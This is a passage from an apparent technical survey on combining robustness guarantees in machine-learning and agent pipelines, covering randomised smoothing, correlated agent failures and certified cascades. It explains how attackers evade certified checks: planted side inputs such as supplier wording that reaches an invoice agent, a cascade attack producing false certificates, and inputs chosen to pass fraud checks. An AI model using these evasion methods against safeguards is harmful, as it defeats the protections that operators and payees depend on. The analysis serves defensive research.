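| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |

Koomullil's formula gives 0.12. Stage 4 has a smaller margin, 0.08, but it doesn't affect the result because no change gets past stage 2. The result here is therefore not the tightest single-layer margin, although Koomullil remarks that it is in most real pipelines. The formula uses only the margins of stages up to and including the first decision, each divided by the gains of the stages before it.

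### Inputs that enter later

Stage 4 can be left out of the combined certificate only if everything it reads comes from stage 3. In Koomullil's theorem, a pipeline is a chain of functions applied to one starting input, so this condition holds. But a pipeline that retrieves documents usually has side inputs, because a later stage reads the documents themselves. If someone has edited one of those documents, the edit enters the pipeline after the decision that was supposed to stop all changes.

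The rule can take side inputs into account if there is a limit on their size. Let cᵢ be the largest change that can reach stage i, and let sᵢ be the largest change that a side input can add there. Then c₁ = e, and for every later stage

cᵢ = gᵢ₋₁ · cᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ.

The proof requires cᵢ to be below mᵢ at every stage, and each gain must cover changes to everything the stage reads. In the seven-stage pipeline, c₃ is zero because stage 2 has gain zero. But c₄ equals s₄, so any side input to stage 4 must shift stage 4's input by less than 0.08. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who leaves the user's question unchanged and shifts stage 4's input by 0.1, even though the advertised limit is 0.12.

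Changes at different points in the pipeline also count against the same allowance. In the three-program invoice example, suppose the measuring program also reads a template from the company's files, which an attacker can alter. The measuring program multiplies the sum of the page and template changes by 3, and the classifier's margin is 0.9, so that sum must stay below 0.3. If the scan changes by 0.1, the straightened page can change by 0.2, which leaves less than 0.1 for the template. If the scan is unchanged, the template can change by any amount below 0.3. As with the payment alarm, separate certificates allowing 0.15 for the scan and 0.3 for the template would not cover both changes at once.

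The first input can also be a side input to a later stage. In the invoice service, the agent reads the invoice as well as the classifier's label, so the wording that the supplier added to the page reaches the agent even if the label stays at "pay". The pipeline as a whole therefore doesn't have gain zero, even though the classifier does within its margin.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) offers a possible way to handle retrieved text. Its transformer has a gain of at most 1 for the query when the context stays fixed, and a separate finite gain for the context. The paper treats the context as a cloud of points and measures changes to it by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is how far the points must move, on average, to turn one cloud into another. A planted document that makes up 5% of the context can therefore shift it by at most 5% of the greatest distance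 between any two points. The designers would still need a small enough context gain, since a finite gain may be far too large to be useful.

This approach can't help when the attacker can change the input without limit. A supplier can rewrite an email completely, for example, so there may be no useful value for sᵢ. Protecting an action from that email requires non-interference instead.

### Measuring changes to text

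A norm is a natural way to measure changes to a scan. Text has no equally natural measure, because a one-word edit can reverse the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word.

One option is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses it to build text classifiers with a gain of 1. On a collection of news articles, their verified accuracy was 38.80% against one edit and 13.93% against two. That gives some protection against typing errors, but an attacker who can add a sentence can make far more than two edits.

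Koomullil instead measures texts after an embedding program has turned each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Search programs use embeddings to find documents close in meaning to a query. For a given query, the software computes how far each paraphrase on a finite list moves the embedding. If the largest movement is R, none of these paraphrases changes the query's similarity to any document by more than R. A document with a similarity of 0.84 therefore stays above a threshold of 0.70 when R is 0.12, because it has 0.14 to spare. With a threshold of 0.75, it has only 0.09 to spare, so the proof fails.

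This certificate is valid against an attacker who must choose from the list. Koomullil acknowledges that it doesn't cover paraphrases outside the list unless someone also proves a limit on the embedding program's gain. In that respect it is more like a thorough test than a certificate for a scan, which covers infinitely many altered pages.

Koomullil's use of this result in the composition theorem is harder to defend. Koomullil gives the embedding stage a gain of 1 and a margin equal to R. But R measures how far paraphrases moved the embedding, while a margin should measure how much movement the pipeline can tolerate. In the seven-stage example, the result of 0.12 comes from this stage. If a worse embedding program moved the same paraphrases by up to 0.3, the margin would rise to 0.3 and so would the pipeline's supposed robustness. A sounder calculation would treat R as the size of the change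 and take the margin from the gap between a document's similarity and the threshold.

Koomullil also ran two pilot studies to test whether edits that change a text's meaning always move its embedding further than paraphrases do. Both drew on a public set of questions that require facts from more than one document. In the first, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions, and three other language models checked them. Every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every paraphrase for 30% of the questions with one embedding model and 20% with another. In the second study, which used 64 passages with a median length of about 110 tokens, the same was true for 100% and 98% of the passages.

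The type of edit explains much of the failure on short questions. With the stronger embedding program, the condition held for 97% of questions when paraphrases changed only details such as spacing or punctuation and harmful edits swapped one named entity for another. It held for only 45% when paraphrases were heavily reworded and harmful edits changed a single attribute, such as a date. That is worrying for an invoice service, where a fraud may change only one number.

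Koomullil sometimes calls this condition the certificate's premise, but the limit on similarity holds without it. The figures of 20% to 30% and 98% to 100% measure how well the embeddings separated changes of meaning from changes of wording, not how often a composed guarantee would apply. None of Koomullil's pilots tested the composition theorem on a multi-stage pipeline.

In the same studies, Koomullil also checked whether a paraphrase changed the set of ten documents that the search returned for the next stage to read. It did so for 81% to 85% of the paraphrases of short questions and 63% to 73% of those of long passages. Most of the documents usually stayed the same, but the gain is zero only if all of them do.

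## How do guarantees that hold only with some probability combine?

The gain-and-margin rule needs a proven gain for every stage, but nobody has proven a useful one for most large networks. Designers can instead add random noise to the input and prove how far an attacker can shift the resulting probabilities. They can also run each stage on many tasks, count how often it succeeds, and combine the success rates. The designers know the distribution of the noise and an attacker can't change it, but a success rate depends on the tasks, which an attacker may be sending.

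### Noise and a vote

*Randomised smoothing* turns any classifier into one with a certified radius. To sort a scanned invoice, the software makes many copies of the scan, adds fresh random noise to every pixel in each, classifies the noisy copies, and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and its standard deviation σ is the noise level.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard formula. Suppose a noisy copy gets the top label with probability p and the runner-up with probability q. Then no change to the scan smaller than

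R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the winner of the vote. The size of the change is its Euclidean distance. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 1.28.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the scan, so altering the scan by r moves the whole cloud by r. If 90% of the cloud lies where the classifier answers "hold", the worst case is a flat boundary between "hold" and "pay", at right angles to the move. That boundary must be 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, so any smaller move leaves more than half of the copies on the "hold" side. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula is tight, meaning nobody who knows only p and q can certify a larger radius.

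On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. A change of size 1 could turn one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 values by 8 of their 255 steps each. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

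The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so the classifier can be an entire pipeline. If the invoice company makes many noisy copies of the scan and runs the straightening, measuring and classifying programs on each one, the formula covers the final label without anyone needing to know any stage's gain. This takes a lot of computation, since certifying one image can require tens of thousands of copies. The method also can't cover the payment itself, because it takes a vote over many runs and the company can pay each invoice only once.

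The company can only estimate p and q by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most 0.1%, the company should expect an average of at most one false certificate per 1,000 invoices.

### Reading the same input more than once

Some pipelines read the input more than once. The invoice company might use one program to find the part of the page that shows the total, and a second to examine that part of the original scan more closely. The formula above covers only one noisy reading. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) extends it to several, using a theory from data protection.

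*Differential privacy* lets an organisation publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. The organisation adds noise to its computation A so that, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(A(d) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) in S) + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that changing one record barely changes the probabilities. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, pointed out that robustness has the same form if the image is the database and the pixels are its records. The radii they certified were smaller than necessary, and Cohen and colleagues later got the tight formula with a proof that doesn't use differential privacy.

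Lyu and colleagues later returned to differential privacy, using a sharper version of it. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) treats privacy as a guessing problem, in which an observer sees an output and tries to tell which of two inputs produced it. The number μ measures how hard this is. The observer can do no better than someone guessing which of two bell curves a number was drawn from, when both curves have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. If the attacker can change the scan by up to r and a program reads it with noise of standard deviation σ, then μ = r/σ. With this measure, Lyu and colleagues recover Cohen and colleagues' formula exactly.

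Two readings with values μ₁ and μ₂ combine into one with μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²). This is true even if the result of the first reading determines what the second one looks at. Several readings with noise σ₁, …, σₖ therefore have the same radius formula as a single reading with noise

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²).

Two readings with noise 1 each act like one reading with noise 1/√2, or about 0.707. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this reduces the radius from 1.28 to 0.91. Four such readings act like one with noise 0.5, and a hundred act like one with noise 0.1. To keep the overall noise at 1 with two equal readings, designers would have to raise the noise in each to about 1.41.

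The radius is smaller because two readings show more of the scan than one does, not because the pipeline adapts to the input. Averaging two separate copies with noise 1 produces one copy with noise 0.707. The extra information helps both the attacker and the classifier, which may become more confident as a result. In this example, p would have to reach about 0.965, with q at 0.035, to bring the radius back to 1.28.

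*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) had already used composition to combine noise in a network's input with noise in its hidden layers. Lyu and colleagues' theorem goes further because it lets the second reading depend on the first noisy result in almost any way.

### What every step has to do

Each step that reads the input must add its own noise, which must count towards the sum. The amount of noise must match how strongly the step responds to a change in the input, so a step that doubles every pixel value needs twice as much.

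The company can sharpen a noisy result, classify it or pass it through ten more programs without reducing the radius, because processing doesn't make the two possible inputs easier to tell apart. But this holds only if the later programs never use the original input. Lecuyer and colleagues warn that the proof fails if a skip connection, which carries values from an early layer of a network straight to a later one, bypasses the noise. The formula gives the same answer, because a reading without noise has σᵢ = 0, which makes both the overall noise and the radius zero.

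In the invoice service, the agent reads the original invoice without noise, so the radius for the label doesn't cover the payment.

The theorem also concerns one input that several steps read. If the measuring program uses a template that an attacker can edit, the company could treat the scan and the template as one long list of numbers and add noise to both. The radius would then apply to the combined change to the scan and the template.

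### Choosing the noise to suit the input

A faint scan becomes unreadable with a little noise, while a clear one can tolerate much more, so the software might choose the noise level σ for each page. The usual formula is then not justified, because its proof compares the original page with the altered one under the same noise, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) emphasises. If σ depends on the page, an attacker who alters the page may alter σ too.

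The resulting error can be large. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. With noise 1, nearly all noisy copies lie about 55 from the original, because the many small random changes add up to almost the same total each time. With noise 0.9, they lie about 50 away. Suppose the software uses noise 1 for image x and 0.9 for an almost identical image x′. A classifier could answer "hold" for anything more than 52.5 from x and "pay" for anything closer. It would answer "hold" for over 99.99% of the noisy copies of x, so the formula would give a radius above 3.7, yet the vote at x′ would be "pay". Real classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, but a sound certificate has to be right for every classifier consistent with the measured probabilities.

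Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) calculated how much the noise can vary between images in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*. For CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, the noise at the altered image must be at least 95.3% of the noise at the original, or their method cannot certify anything. For ImageNet the figure is 99.4%. They concluded that earlier methods for adapting the noise had no valid guarantee.

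*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) presents one sound way to adapt the noise level to each image, which is to treat the choice of level as a classification problem and certify it. One smoothed model picks a noise level from a short list, and a second model classifies the image with that noise. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, since the noise level and the label must both stay the same. The bounds on the probability of a false certificate add up, so if each certificate fails with probability at most 0.05%, the pair fails with probability at most 0.1%, whether or not the failures are related.

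Sun and colleagues' method certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier adaptive method. It used about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Its accuracy without an attack was lower, 70.5% compared with 76.5%, so it is not better at every radius.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, instead fix the total budget for μ² in advance and allocate it as the software runs. They applied this to a program that builds a clean image from pure noise in 20 steps, using the input until the budget runs out. At noise level 1.5, their best version gave certified correct answers on 46.8% of 250 ImageNet images, against 45.6% for a non-adaptive method, a difference of three images. At noise level 1, a simpler method with a single denoising step did better than either.

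### Results with two readings

Lyu and colleagues tested their theorem on a two-step pipeline. The first step takes a noisy image and gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much it seems to matter. The second step takes the weighted image with fresh noise added. If the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, dimming the irrelevant pixels reduces the total change that reaches the second step, which can then use less noise.

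| Images | Measure | Ordinary smoothing | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs placed on larger backgrounds | Accuracy without attack, σ = 1 | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Faces, with the mouth open or closed | Certified accuracy when each pixel may change by 0.004, σ = 0.5 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | Certified accuracy when each pixel may change by 0.001, σ = 0.5 | 48.9% | 50.5% |

The gains were largest on tests that Lyu and colleagues built so that most of each image was irrelevant. On plain CIFAR-10 photographs, a fixed set of weights did slightly better at two of the three noise levels. The second reading also raised the time to certify one image from about 12 seconds to 26. The advantage disappears if the limit is on Euclidean distance, because the attacker can then make the entire allowed change to the pixels that keep their full weight.

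### Multiplying success rates

The best figure available for an agent that reads documents and uses tools is usually a success rate. Suppose two programs check invoices for fraud, and in tests each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of fraudulent invoices get past both. If they miss exactly the same invoices, 10% get past both, and if they never miss the same invoice, none do. Testing the programs separately can't show which of these cases applies.

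The *Fréchet bounds* give the full range. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For a chain of m stages with success rates p₁, …, pₘ, the corresponding range is

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

If four stages each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed together between 60% and 90% of the time, and the product rule gives 65.6%. With success rates of 75%, the range is 0% to 75%. The lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, and Sun and colleagues added the failure rates of their two certificates in the same way. Their failure rates are tiny, so adding them barely weakens the guarantee, but for agents that often fail, adding can leave no guarantee.

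Some designers assume independence to avoid this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes asking one language model the same question several times and taking a vote. Its main analysis assumes that the errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. A new seed can change the words the model produces, but every call uses the same weights.

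*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives each task its own failure rate instead, and treats calls as independent only within a given task. If the model always fails on 10% of invoices and never on the rest, making ten calls per invoice still misses 10% of invoices, the same as making one. The paper also lowers the success rate of a program that checks another's work to account for causes of error the two share. A checker that normally catches 90% of errors catches only 45% if it shares the cause of the error half the time.

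Using different models doesn't ensure independence. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that different models often share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. It adds that the voting program can fail too, which sets a minimum failure rate that extra agents can't reduce.

### How often agents fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured the dependence directly. They gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The first agent in each pair handed its work to the second, and ordinary code, not a language model, scored each agent's work. The first agent always used Mistral Small. The second used Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from another company. Each of these three arrangements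 ran on 6,000 tasks, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the results.

| Model in the second agent | First failed | Second failed | Both failed | Both, if independent | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
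| Different model, different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

When the two agents used the same model, the second failed 92% of the missions that the first failed and 1.4% of the others. Using different models weakened this link, but joint failures were still 1.9 to 2.4 times as common as the product rule predicts. Choosing models from different companies made no consistent further difference, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses. The last column misleadingly favours staying with the same company, because the smaller model was weaker and often failed alone.

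A bad handoff could explain some of this, since the second agent works from what the first one produced, but it can't explain everything. In smaller additional tests where the agents never saw each other's output, two copies of the same model still failed together significantly more often than two different models. It is less clear whether a different model helps because it has different weaknesses or because it is better or worse overall, since the replacements differed from the original in both respects.

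### Redundant checks and chains

The same dependence can hurt or help, depending on how the stages are combined. If either of two checks is enough to stop a fraud, the fraud gets through only when both fail. With two copies of Mistral Small, the product rule predicts that both fail on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. If both agents must succeed, as in a chain, the dependence helps, because failures that fall on the same missions leave more missions with no failure. The product rule predicts that both succeed on 38.1% of missions, but both succeeded on 59.7%.

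For two stages, Bhardwaj and colleagues show that both gaps equal the covariance between the stages' successes, a measure of how much they vary together. The covariance here is about 0.216, so the product rule overestimates the success probability of the redundant checks by about 21.6 percentage points and underestimates that of the chain by the same amount.

Dependence between failures also weakens majority voting, which is a form of redundancy. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three agents that each fail 39% of the time. If the failures were independent, a two-out-of-three vote would fail 33.8% of the time. With dependence similar to what they measured, it could fail about 37% of the time, so the two extra agents would help very little.

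The product rule underestimates a chain's success rate only when the dependence between stages is positive, so it isn't always a conservative estimate. If two stages each succeed 90% of the time and never fail on the same task, the chain succeeds 80% of the time, slightly less than the 81% given by the rule.

### A lower bound from measured combinations

Measuring how often stages succeed together can give a better lower bound than assuming nothing about their dependence, and it doesn't require assuming independence. Suppose three stages each succeed on 60% of tasks. From those rates alone, the Fréchet lower bound on all three succeeding together is zero. If tests show that every pair succeeds together on 46.5% of tasks, then the first stage succeeds while the second fails on 60 − 46.5 = 13.5% of tasks, and the same is true of the first and third. Even if those failures never overlap, all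 three stages succeed on at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues do the same calculation for larger systems with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a quantity under given constraints. Four stages can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. The programme finds the lowest chance that all four succeed under any assignment of probabilities to those combinations that agrees with the measurements, allowing for sampling error. The result is a lower bound at a chosen level of confidence. It requires no assumption about how the stages' failures are related, but it does assume that the missions are independent of one another.

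One test used four copies of the same model, each of which had attempted 717 missions. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, the programme guaranteed that all four would succeed at least 24.55% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guaranteed minimum to 41.16%. The observed rate of all four succeeding was 53.28%.

The floor is conservative partly because it does not use the most informative measurement, how often all four succeeded. An ordinary 95% confidence bound computed from that figure would be about 50%. The linear programme is therefore most useful when parts of a pipeline have run together but the whole pipeline never has. Its size doubles with every added stage, so it becomes impractical for long pipelines.

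Fitting a formula for the dependence can fail badly, although it seems simpler. In the three-stage example, a common bell-curve model that matches the single and pair rates predicts that all three stages succeed 39% of the time, but the true rate could be 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that worst case and used the model to compute lower bounds meant to be correct 95% of the time. The bounds were correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000, because more data made them more precise around the wrong number. The linear programme's bound was correct in every trial.

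### Tasks chosen by an attacker

None of these success rates is a certificate against an attacker. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict their guarantee to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested, and an attacker can change the mix of missions. Suppose two fraud checks are independent and together miss 1% of ordinary fraudulent invoices. A supplier who submits varied invoices would need about 100 attempts, on average, to find one that passes both. The supplier can then keep sending similar invoices, and the checks may miss nearly all of them.

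Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its radius covers every altered page within the limit, however the attacker found it. The only randomness is in the noise, which the company draws after the page arrives and must keep unpredictable. The chance of a false certificate therefore can't be added to a failure rate measured on test tasks. If a smoothed classifier has a 0.1% chance of a false certificate and the agent after it fails on 1% of test tasks, the company can't conclude that the pipeline withstands 98.9% of attacks, because the 1% doesn't limit what an attacker could make the agent do.

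## Why can certified parts form an uncertified whole?

The guarantees described so far apply to pipelines that run the same programs in the same order on every input. Many systems instead choose which programs to run based on the input, for example by passing it to a second model when the first has low confidence. If an attacker can influence that choice, the system can fail even if every certificate in it is correct.

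### A cascade of two classifiers

Suppose the invoice company trains two classifiers, A and B, each with a sound certifier for page changes of size up to 1. The company runs A first and uses its label if A's certifier succeeds. Otherwise it tries B. If neither certifier succeeds, it uses B's label without a certificate. This is a *cascade*, and its designers treat the output as certified whenever the certifier for the model that supplied the label succeeded. Cascades are attractive because they seem to cover every page that either model can certify, and building one doesn't require knowing how the models work inside.

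Mangal and colleagues proved that this rule is unsound. A simplified case, in which a page is a single number, shows why. A labels every page above 0 "pay" and the rest "hold". B labels every page below 2 "hold" and the rest "pay". The original page is at 0.8, and the supplier moves it to 1.2.

| | Original page (0.8) | Altered page (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | "pay", not certified | "pay", certified |
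| Model B | "hold", certified | "hold", not certified |
| Cascade | "hold", certified | "pay", certified |

The original page is 0.8 from the point where A's label switches and 1.2 from the point where B's does, so A's certifier fails and B's succeeds. On the altered page the distances are reversed, so A's certifier succeeds and B's fails. A change of 0.4 has therefore turned a certified "hold" into a certified "pay", even though neither model changes its label and all four certifier results are correct.

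Soundness guarantees that a certified label stays the same on nearby pages, but not that the certifier will also succeed on those pages. The cascade uses the certifiers' success to choose which model's label to output, so the supplier can change that choice without changing either model's label.

The attack works only if the models already disagree about the original page. If A's certifier succeeds on the altered page, its certificate covers the original too, so A must have labelled the original "pay" as well. The company could therefore repair the cascade by certifying a page only when all the models give it the same label and the last model's certifier succeeds. On any nearby page, a model whose certifier succeeds would then give that same label, and if no certifier succeeds, the last model would still give it. But the repaired cascade certifies no page that the last model couldn't certify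 alone, which removes the reason for building it.

### Attacks on published cascades

Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained in 2018 to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. Each contained between two and seven models. For each image, the attack selected the models that disagreed with the cascade's label and the last model, which supplies the label when no model can certify its answer. It then searched for a small change to the image that would make the cascade use one of those models and produce a different label.

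| Images and limit on the change | Certified and correct, best single model | Certified and correct, according to the cascade | Still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 per pixel | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| Digits, 0.3 per pixel | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| Digits, Euclidean distance 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 43.46% |
| Photographs, 2/255 per pixel | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
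| Photographs, 8/255 per pixel | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

In the first two rows, the attack succeeded on almost 89% of the images that the cascade had certified and classified correctly. The photograph cascades were much more resistant, but the attack found false certificates in all 15.

In tests by Mangal and colleagues, seven of 15 cascades had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best single model, although the paper says this happened almost always. Six of the seven fell short by more than eight points, and the other by less than a tenth of a point. The remaining eight cascades may still be less robust than they look, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The attack mostly used a faster substitute for the real certifiers. When it used the real ones on one digit cascade, accuracy under attack fell from 7.67% to 4.93%.

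Wong and colleagues' training method probably made the digit cascades worse. They trained each later model only on images that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so training did little to make it classify the other images correctly. In one cascade of six digit models, an equally weighted vote was right on 61.68% of the test images, while the best single model was right on 98.96%, so an attacker had many disagreements to exploit.

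### Letting the models vote

Mangal and colleagues also designed a sound way to combine certified models. Each model gets a fixed share of the vote, and the label with the largest share wins, whether or not the models behind it are certified. The ensemble certifies the winning label only if, for every rival label,

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for the rival.

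Suppose five models have one vote each. Three are certified for "hold", one is certified for "pay", and one is uncertified. The certified votes can't change on any nearby page. At worst the uncertified vote goes to "pay", and "hold" still wins by three to two. If one of the "hold" models were uncertified, "hold" would have only two guaranteed votes against a possible three for "pay". The vote would then get no certificate under the rule, even though "hold" would still win on the original page.

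Voting is sound because the certifiers' results affect only whether the ensemble issues a certificate, not which label it outputs. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making a certifier succeed or fail on the altered page.

The scheme has two drawbacks. Every model has to run on every input, and a certificate requires several models to be certified for the same label at once. Wong and colleagues' models had been trained to cover different images, so equal voting certified correct answers on only 0.01% of the digits in the first row of the table, compared with 95.54% for the best single model. When Mangal and colleagues used software to choose the voting shares, one model usually received more than 99% of the vote, so the ensemble was little more than that model.

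They also trained three models on the full training set, but these were too similar for voting to help. Voting never certified more correct answers than the best single model in any of the experiments, though in principle it could. If three models each certify 50 of 100 images, and exactly two models certify each of the first 75, the ensemble certifies 75.

Other designs avoid the problem by certifying the combined system as a single model. For example, designers can average the models' scores and apply randomised smoothing to the result, though this requires many more runs. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' smoothing method is sound because it certifies the choice of noise level as well as the label.

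### Connected systems and non-interference

Computer security researchers met a similar problem decades earlier. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each satisfy non-interference but violate it when connected. The problem arises in systems that can produce different outputs from the same input. For these systems, non-interference can be defined as requiring that untrusted data not change which protected outputs are possible.

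Suppose two programs exchange messages and count them. Each also sends messages of its own at unpredictable times. When a stop signal arrives, each program publishes whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each program satisfies non-interference on its own because, however many messages a supplier sends it, it may have sent an odd or an even number, so both results remain possible.

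Now suppose the two programs send messages only to each other, delivery is instant, and the stop signal reaches both at the same time. Every message between them adds one to both counts, so the two published results always match. If the supplier sends one message to the first program, only that program's count goes up and the results differ. If a company released payments only when the results matched, the supplier could block the payments by sending that message.

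The programs' own messages had hidden the supplier's influence, and the connection exposed it by making both programs count the same messages. This failure requires a connection in both directions. If the second program sent its messages elsewhere, it could again publish either result, whatever the first one published. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved the general case, which McCullough had conjectured, that non-interference composes when there is no feedback. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves non-interference when there is feedback.

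If every part has a stronger property called restrictiveness, the whole has it too, even with feedback. Roughly, restrictiveness requires that an untrusted message not change which protected results are possible, whatever arrives next. The message counters lack this property because, if the supplier's message arrives immediately before the stop signal, the program has no time to send another message to hide it.

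Restrictiveness solves the problem only if all the connected systems have it. McLean (1994) pointed out that researchers knew restrictive systems could be combined with one another, but knew nothing about combining them with systems that satisfied some other property. McLean proposed a theory intended to cover such mixed combinations for a large class of properties and several kinds of connection. Mixed combinations matter in practice because parts from different suppliers are unlikely to come with the same guarantee. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) noted that more than one property can satisfy the same security policy, so designers can look for one that still holds under the connections they need.

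### What a general composition theorem would require

In both examples, the parts exchange something that their separate guarantees don't cover. In the cascade it is the certifier's verdict, and in the message counters it is the extra messages. An attacker who can influence the exchange can change the final result while each part still satisfies its own specification.

Cryptography has a theorem that rules this out for a large class of systems. In 2001 Ran Canetti introduced *universal composability*, which compares a real protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. For secure messaging, the trusted party would take a message from the sender and hand it to the recipient. A protocol is universally composable if no outside program can distinguish the real protocol under attack from the trusted party under some simulated attack. The outside program chooses all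 the inputs, receives all the outputs and can communicate with the attacker throughout.

That last condition makes the parts safe to combine, because any larger system built around the protocol is just another outside program, including one that feeds outputs back as inputs or runs other protocols at the same time. By Canetti's theorem, designers can prove the larger system secure with the trusted party in place, then replace the trusted party with the real protocol. Some basic cryptographic tasks can't meet the condition unless the participants share a trusted starting point, such as a random string that none of them chose.

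Machine learning lacks several things that such a theorem would need. The most basic is a description of what a perfect component would do. A cryptographer can specify what a secure channel should do in a few lines, but nobody can write down the right label for every possible scan of an invoice. A weaker specification might require only that the label never change within a distance ε, but as explained earlier, no useful classifier can satisfy that at every input.

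The specification would therefore have to define where the classifier is robust and where it isn't, and an attacker can move a page from one region to the other, as happened in the cascade. Most certificates also apply to only one given input, whereas Canetti's outside program can supply any input. A cryptographic proof can usually show that the chance of failure is negligible for every input. A certifier that fails on a third of ordinary images leaves far too many inputs uncovered for the same argument to work.

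### Side effects of single defences

Developers often combine defences without a proof that they work together. They may filter the training data, train the model to resist altered images, and then remove some of its parameters to weaken any backdoor. Most such defences have been tested but not certified, so a conflict between them doesn't contradict a proof, but it shows how one step can remove what another relied on. This can happen without an attacker, because the developer changes the model between one defence and the next.

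*Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) surveys how seven kinds of defence affect eight kinds of risk, including risks that a defence was never meant to address. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered examples, makes evasion harder. It also makes it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, because the model memorises some of the altered examples. Removing unusual records can also leave other records more exposed, because the model memorises them after retraining.

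Differential privacy can help certify robustness when the noise is added to the input, but may reduce robustness when the noise is added during training. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite evidence that private training leaves the training records closer to the boundary between classes, so smaller changes can switch a label. They also cite a study in which private training made models more robust with suitable settings, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

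They suggest that most of these side effects arise because defences change how much a model overfits or memorises its training data. To predict an interaction, a researcher lists the factors that the defence and the risk have in common, such as the distance between the training records and the class boundary, and checks whether the defence changes each factor in a way that raises the risk. They made two new predictions this way and confirmed both by experiment. But a defence often raises the risk through some factors and lowers it through others, and the researcher then has to judge which factor dominates, so the predictions are more hypotheses to test than dependable forecasts.

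### Predicting which defences conflict

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, studied how one defence affects another. Their method, Def\Con, needs no experiments. It takes two defences in the order a developer applies them and checks when each one acts (before, during or after training).

| When the defences act | What the later defence does | Prediction |
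|---|---|---|
| Same stage | Changes the whole model or every training record | Conflict |
| Same stage | Changes only some records or outputs, or nothing | No conflict |
| Different stages | Removes a weakness that the earlier defence uses | Conflict |
| Different stages | Anything else | No conflict |

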